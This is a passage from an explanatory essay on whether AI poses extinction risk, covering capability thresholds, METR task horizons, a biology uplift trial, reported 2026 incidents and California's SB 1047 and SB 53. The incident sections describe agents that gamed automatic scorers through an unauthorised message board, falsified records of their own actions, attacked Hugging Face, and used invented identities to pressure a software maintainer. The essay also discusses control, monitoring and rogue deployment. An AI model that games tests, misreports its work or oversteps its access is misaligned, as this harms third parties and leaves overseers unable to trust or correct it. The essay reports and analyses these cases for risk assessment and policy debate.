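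The alternative would be to experiment, but the direct experiment could kill everyone, and even indirect ones may require building more powerful AI. Kovarik and his co-authors therefore suggest that the process leading to extinction could be undetectable with current scientific methods. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. If they are right about the methods, we should expect no proof of danger even if the danger is real, so the lack of proof is not evidence of either safety or danger.

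Kovarik and his co-authors suspect that a good model would be too complex, but they don't prove it. Carnot found the highest possible efficiency of a heat engine without designing the best engine, and somebody might likewise prove something about extremely powerful AI without working out its best strategy. They also acknowledge that researchers could split the problem into parts simple enough to study separately. And their analysis covers only accidents with an AI that pursues the wrong goal. Assessing whether AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen doesn't require a model of unlimited power.

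### Defining the danger by an ability

AI developers can test for some dangers without defining AGI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for each.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. To reach the Critical level, a model must find and exploit such flaws, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. A model can also reach this level by carrying out a complete attack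 on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, which reports the September 2026 decision to put Astra in that category.

Testers could give a model up-to-date copies of many protected systems, such as an operating system, a web browser and the control software for a power station, without telling it where to look. The model has crossed the threshold if it finds unknown flaws in many of them and writes attacks that work, without a person correcting its mistakes. It hasn't crossed the threshold if it only exploits published flaws, describes a flaw but can't use it, or succeeds against a single system. For the other route, testers could build a copy of a company's well-defended network and give the model no instructions except to steal the payroll records.

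Assessing a model's dangers doesn't require deciding whether it is generally intelligent. Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify a system as safe for every possible use, because there are too many uses to check. But showing that a system is dangerous takes far less. If a model can break into a well-defended hospital network by itself, people have good reason to restrict it, whatever else it can do.

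Two testers applying the thresholds could still disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one has to be. Khlaaf and West object more fundamentally that an ability isn't a risk. Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and both depend on where people use the system. The same model would pose much less risk on an isolated computer than if anyone could buy access to it.

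Khlaaf and West contrast such thresholds with the safety levels that engineers set for protective equipment. At the lowest level, the equipment may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it has to work, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. Engineers choose the level after society has decided how much risk it will accept. AI companies mostly write their own thresholds, and Khlaaf and West think this lets the companies decide how much risk is acceptable when the public should decide it.

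Capability thresholds also work less well for the abilities that matter most in the runaway scenario. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has a separate group of "research categories", which include a model's ability to copy itself without help, deliberately do badly on tests, and get around safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI understood these areas poorly or couldn't yet test them well enough. A test of how well a model hides its abilities is hard to design, because the model might hide that ability too.

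Even a perfect test would cover only some of the steps to extinction. After a model reached the Critical level, someone would have to use it for a large attack, or the model would have to start one itself. The attack would have to get past the defenders and do damage far beyond computers, and people everywhere would have to fail to recover. Researchers can test the early steps on copies of real networks, but not whether humanity would survive the later ones, which the threshold doesn't define. An airbag's injury limit was useful because researchers had compared dummy readings with what happened to human bodies. No comparable evidence links a Critical rating to a number of deaths.

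## What tests of present AI systems show, and whether to act on them

An AI system that runs out of control can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable of serious harm, it does something harmful that nobody asked for, people fail to stop it, and the damage spreads until it threatens humanity as a whole. The misuse scenario differs mainly in that a person supplies the harmful intention. By October 2026 researchers had plenty of evidence about capability, some about harmful behaviour, a little about whether people can stop it, and none about damage on that scale.

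### What the systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. The tasks are more than a hundred pieces of software work. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

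chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. The shorter figure matters more when deciding whether to leave an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) unsupervised.

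Horizons have grown fast. GPT-4, from 2023, managed tasks of about three and a half minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which takes its numbers from METR's data file, gives about 4.9 hours (margin of error 2.7 to 10.4 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Models would get from 4.9 hours to a month of full-time work in about 15 months at the faster rate, or three years at the slower one.

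The measure has now reached its ceiling. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it regards any reading above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. To make a reliable estimate, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and strong models fail too few of the present ones. When Metavert consulted METR's page on 6 October 2026, its log showed no updates since 8 May, so the page was little help in judging how much stronger the newest models were.

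Tests of particular skills can show more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and checks whether a model can attack them from start to finish. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten.

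A good test score can exaggerate what a model can do in practice. According to a METR note listed in METR (2026), the people who maintain software projects would reject many AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam scores for a similar reason. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the only sure way to measure a system's usefulness is to have people try it in their jobs.

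In one experiment, AI models helped novices with laboratory biology much less than the models' exam results might suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

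The trial's main result was therefore null, but so few people succeeded in either group that it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6, which includes no effect. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists. It can't show what the stronger models of 2026 would do, or how much any model would help someone who already had the skills.

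### What they do when nobody asks

Capability tests measure the best a model can do. Finding out what a model tends to do is harder, because the tester has to give it a chance to misbehave without suggesting that it do so. In its February 2026 progress report, METR was still only exploring ways to assess whether AI systems would take catastrophic actions in practice. That July, two groups of testers who were trying to measure hacking skills accidentally got evidence of how models tend to behave.

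While OpenAI was running agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both non-profits.

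Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised shared message board to help each other cheat at the exercises. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents joined it. Their written reasoning suggests that their most common purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though all the cases the investigators saw were tests that a reader would easily notice. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

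OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Almost all of the about 1,300 transcripts came from that one week, although OpenAI has said its agents had been using such boards in training since May. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

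AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge, which the institute carried out with seven models in one month. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment.

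The institute's count of its runs lets us work out something like a rate:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

This is about as close as anyone has come to a crash rate for AI misbehaviour, but it applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. Finding no bad runs in 44 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

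The institute also can't yet tell when the agents understood they were acting in the real world and when they thought it was a fictional exercise. Still, according to Scientific American, the institute considered the Mythos 5 case the clearest example it had seen of sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this sort of thing "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). A genie in a story grants the wish in a way the wisher never intended.

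METR has also listed 44 incidents involving the big developers' agents, The Decoder reports. Some agents did things their users didn't want, some escaped from a test environment, and some made up their results. The list shows that the problem isn't confined to one company, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Calculating a rate from 44 car crashes would likewise require knowing how many miles people had driven.

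Some researchers doubt that studies of AI misbehaviour show much. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares research on scheming AI with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were too ready to see human qualities in their animals and relied on striking anecdotes. Summerfield's team finds the same faults in much of the work on AI, along with vague theories about what scheming is and missing control conditions. For example, if a researcher tells a model to reach its goal at all costs and the model then lies, we need to know how often it lies without that instruction.

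This criticism only partly applies to the July incidents, because neither OpenAI nor AISI had set out to make a model misbehave, and the people affected were real. But most of what happened at AISI came from a single agent's run, which is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. The explanation for why OpenAI's agents joined the attack relies on what they wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

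Anthropic, which makes Mythos 5, rated the risk from misalignment in its models as "low" in September 2026. A misaligned system is one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The company knows more than any outsider about how it trained its models, so its opinion is some evidence, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer. It had rated the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, as "very low" in a report of October 2025. If the two ratings use the same scale, the new one may be slightly less reassuring.

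Tests now give strong evidence that AI systems sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for, but how often they would do so in ordinary use is still unknown. The agents mostly seemed to be looking for ways to pass a test, so the evidence doesn't show any settled hostility to people. That is little reassurance on its own, because the runaway scenario doesn't require hostility.

### Whether people can stop them

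People did stop both incidents. At AISI, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and the institute ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and staff found it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on an alert human.

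OpenAI took longer. According to Greenblatt, the company has said that agents kept compromising its own systems after 13 July. Together with the message boards that had existed since May, this suggests that a leading developer can fail for weeks to notice what its agents are doing, or to stop it.

METR had examined this weakness a few months earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. This is a judgement about what could have happened, and it concerns only the smallest version of the danger.

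Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on several layers of protection so that one failure isn't fatal. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was one such layer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, accepts in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability. It compares using them on much stronger systems to using a good password against a foreign intelligence service. Even a spy agency with excellent computer security has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the enemy.

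No test can decide between these two positions yet, because both sides agree about present systems. So far, people have contained agents that made little effort to hide from them, which is only weak evidence that they could contain a system better at hiding than people are.

### From a hacked website to a catastrophe

As far as anyone knows, nobody has died in these incidents. To predict extinction from them, we have to assume that stronger systems will keep misbehaving despite better training, that they will act on a much larger scale without people regaining control, and that they will do lasting damage in the physical world, where the agents of 2026 have little reach. Each assumption could be true, but an attack on a website does not establish any of them.

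Suppose that two people break the risk into the four conditions, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| | Capability | Harmful behaviour | Failure to stop it | Vast harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, before the tests | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Sceptic, after the tests | 100% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pessimist, before the tests | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
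| Pessimist, after the tests | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These numbers are invented, and no test so far justifies putting either of the first two columns at 100%. If tests did justify 100% in both, each person's estimate would rise tenfold, but the two would still disagree by a factor of fifty, because most of their disagreement is about whether people would lose control for good and what would happen then. In practice, the evidence would slightly change the other columns too, since agents that falsify their records should also make us less confident that people will notice in time.

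### Signs that the danger is getting closer

Even if nobody can observe the final step, people can agree in advance on what would show that it was approaching. Blake Richards of McGill University and three other AI researchers proposed such signs in their 2023 essay in Noema. They argue that species have died out because others competed with them for resources, hunted them or changed their environment, and that AI can't do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity and chips, build its data centres and repair it. An AI system would have no reason to get rid of people until machines could run the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. It also couldn't kill people in large numbers unless it controlled weapons of mass destruction.

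Richards and his co-authors call these conditions checkpoints. Each would take years of visible effort to reach, so people could notice and change course. The group concludes that research on extinction should continue but it shouldn't be a global priority unless the warning signs appear.

Swoboda and colleagues turned the argument into a list of five checkpoints, drawing also on Steven Pinker, who says that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one, and on Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2016 Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he had come to think that AI was an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.) None of the five had clearly been reached by October 2026:

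| Checkpoint | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligent AI | Not reached |
| People give up control of the resources AI needs | Not reached, though companies have built far more data centres since 2023 |
| Machines run the whole economy | Not close, especially in mining, construction and repair |
| AI gets access to weapons of mass destruction | No public evidence that any government has allowed it |
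| People can no longer shut a dangerous system down | Not reached, since people ended the July incidents |

By the standard that Richards and his co-authors set, extinction by a rogue AI is still a distant prospect. This is real evidence for the sceptical view, and people who worry about AI should say what they expect to change first, and when.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would protect anyone. Four of the five matter only once a superintelligence exists, and it would by definition be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It might earn money on financial markets, talk people into helping it, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places so that nobody could switch it off. The other checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. To use it, people would have to recognise that a new model was dangerous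 before finishing it, and then agree to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

This criticism risks being circular, because a superintelligence that can do anything will get past any checkpoint by definition. But the July incidents, which involved much less capable AI, give the criticism some support. The checkpoints depend on AI having only the access people grant it, and nobody had granted OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face. On the other hand, Richards and his co-authors said that the best defence against manipulation by AI was to train people to resist it, as companies do with fraudulent emails, and in AISI's worst case a wary human did resist.

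A more practical weakness is that the checkpoints have no thresholds. Nobody has said, for example, whether machines doing 40% of the work in chip factories would count as a warning, who would measure that share, or what anyone would then have to do. A checkpoint is easy to ignore if reaching it has no consequences. An injury limit in a crash test is useful because a car that exceeds it can't go on sale.

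### Does a speculative risk deserve less attention?

Narayanan and Kapoor give the word "speculative" a more exact meaning than most people do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a risk is speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero, and research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. They see a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade as different, because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will unfold, which more research is unlikely to resolve.

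By this definition, they count a catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, because it depends on assumptions about how people will build and use AI that research might show to be false. They think, for instance, that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry would fail its early trials, and its makers would redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job.

The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. It argues that someone who knew the whole future would put the chance of a nuclear war at 0% or 100% too. Forecasters also disagree about that risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Both risks could be decided by facts we don't know, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The group also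 points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although there is no precise model of that either.

The AI Futures Project's larger complaint is that people who call a risk speculative treat uncertainty as if it were safety. Its example comes from early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people looked at how fast it was growing and expected a pandemic. Others thought the worst scenarios unlikely, since most such scares come to nothing, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The AI Futures Project says this second group mistook uncertainty for safety. It admits that one could instead pick false alarms, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but says it only wants people to use their best judgement under uncertainty.

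The group seems right that the difference between AI and nuclear war is one of degree, but that difference can still affect what to do next. If a few years of research could show that the risk is close to zero, it makes sense to fund that research before imposing expensive restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, by funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, requiring companies to report accidents, and protecting employees who speak out.

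Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to build resilience, or society's ability to absorb harm from any source. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find security flaws in their own networks, and firms that make custom DNA could screen orders. These measures would help whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a government measure is harder to justify if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't themselves causing the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. A ban on releasing certain models could do all three.

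They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also argue that limiting who has powerful AI would work for only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. The AI Futures Project replies that spreading powerful AI widely doesn't obviously make it easier for a government to respond to a shock. Giving the systems to defenders as well doesn't help if the systems are misaligned.

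Both camps favour openness from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project describes its opponents as perhaps 75% allies. They disagree about how often a measure against one danger would make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting open models might help to contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project answers that it does not want to ban open models while allowing companies' closed models, which it expects to become dangerous well before open ones do. It thinks that rules for companies and treaties between countries would reduce both dangers. Where a trade-off remains, it wants governments to take into account the chance that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

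### The cost of waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about a hundred experts wrote for governments with Bengio as chair, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI ability could leave them unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

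To see what the choice depends on, suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do $100 billion of damage unless the government spends $10 billion on a precaution. A $1 billion study would reveal whether the danger is real.

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $50 billion |
| Take the precaution now | $10 billion |
| Study first, and the answer always comes in time | $6 billion |
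| Study first, with a 20% chance that the damage comes before the answer | $15 billion |

Studying first is the best policy if the answer is sure to come in time. If there is about a 9% chance that the answer comes too late, studying first and acting now are equally good, and at 20% acting now is better. Doing nothing is the worst policy in every case, but "wait for more evidence" often amounts to doing nothing when nobody funds the study.

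The disagreement over whether to wait is largely about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to learn. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to far surpass people soon afterwards. The growth in METR's time horizons fits the second view better so far, but those horizons measure what models can do in software, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about how quickly institutions adopt AI.

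Some precautions also produce evidence, which makes the dilemma less stark. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to investigate serious incidents and to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Air-crash investigators have similar access. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days and couldn't cover certain subjects.

### Two Californian bills

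In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers that failed to do so.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried that it would burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and he argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive as the large ones it covered. In his veto message he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he didn't want to settle for a law that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

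It is reasonable to ask for evidence about where AI is heading, but California had few means of getting it, because the companies held most of the relevant information and decided how much to publish. In June 2025, a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto recommended more openness from developers. They also argued that a government can act before it has seen the harm, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

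Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. In its reply a few months earlier, the AI Futures Project had counted no laws against catastrophic misalignment. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

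The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and to follow what they publish. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models used only inside the company. This matters because, as Greenblatt reports, the main model in the attack on Hugging Face was internal, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A company that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

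SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent a harm that nobody had yet seen, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they know. Disclosure is much easier to justify on the present evidence and places little burden on developers if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But SB 53 is also much weaker, since loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company could therefore argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, falls outside the definition. Even when a developer reports an incident, the law does not require it to stop using the model.
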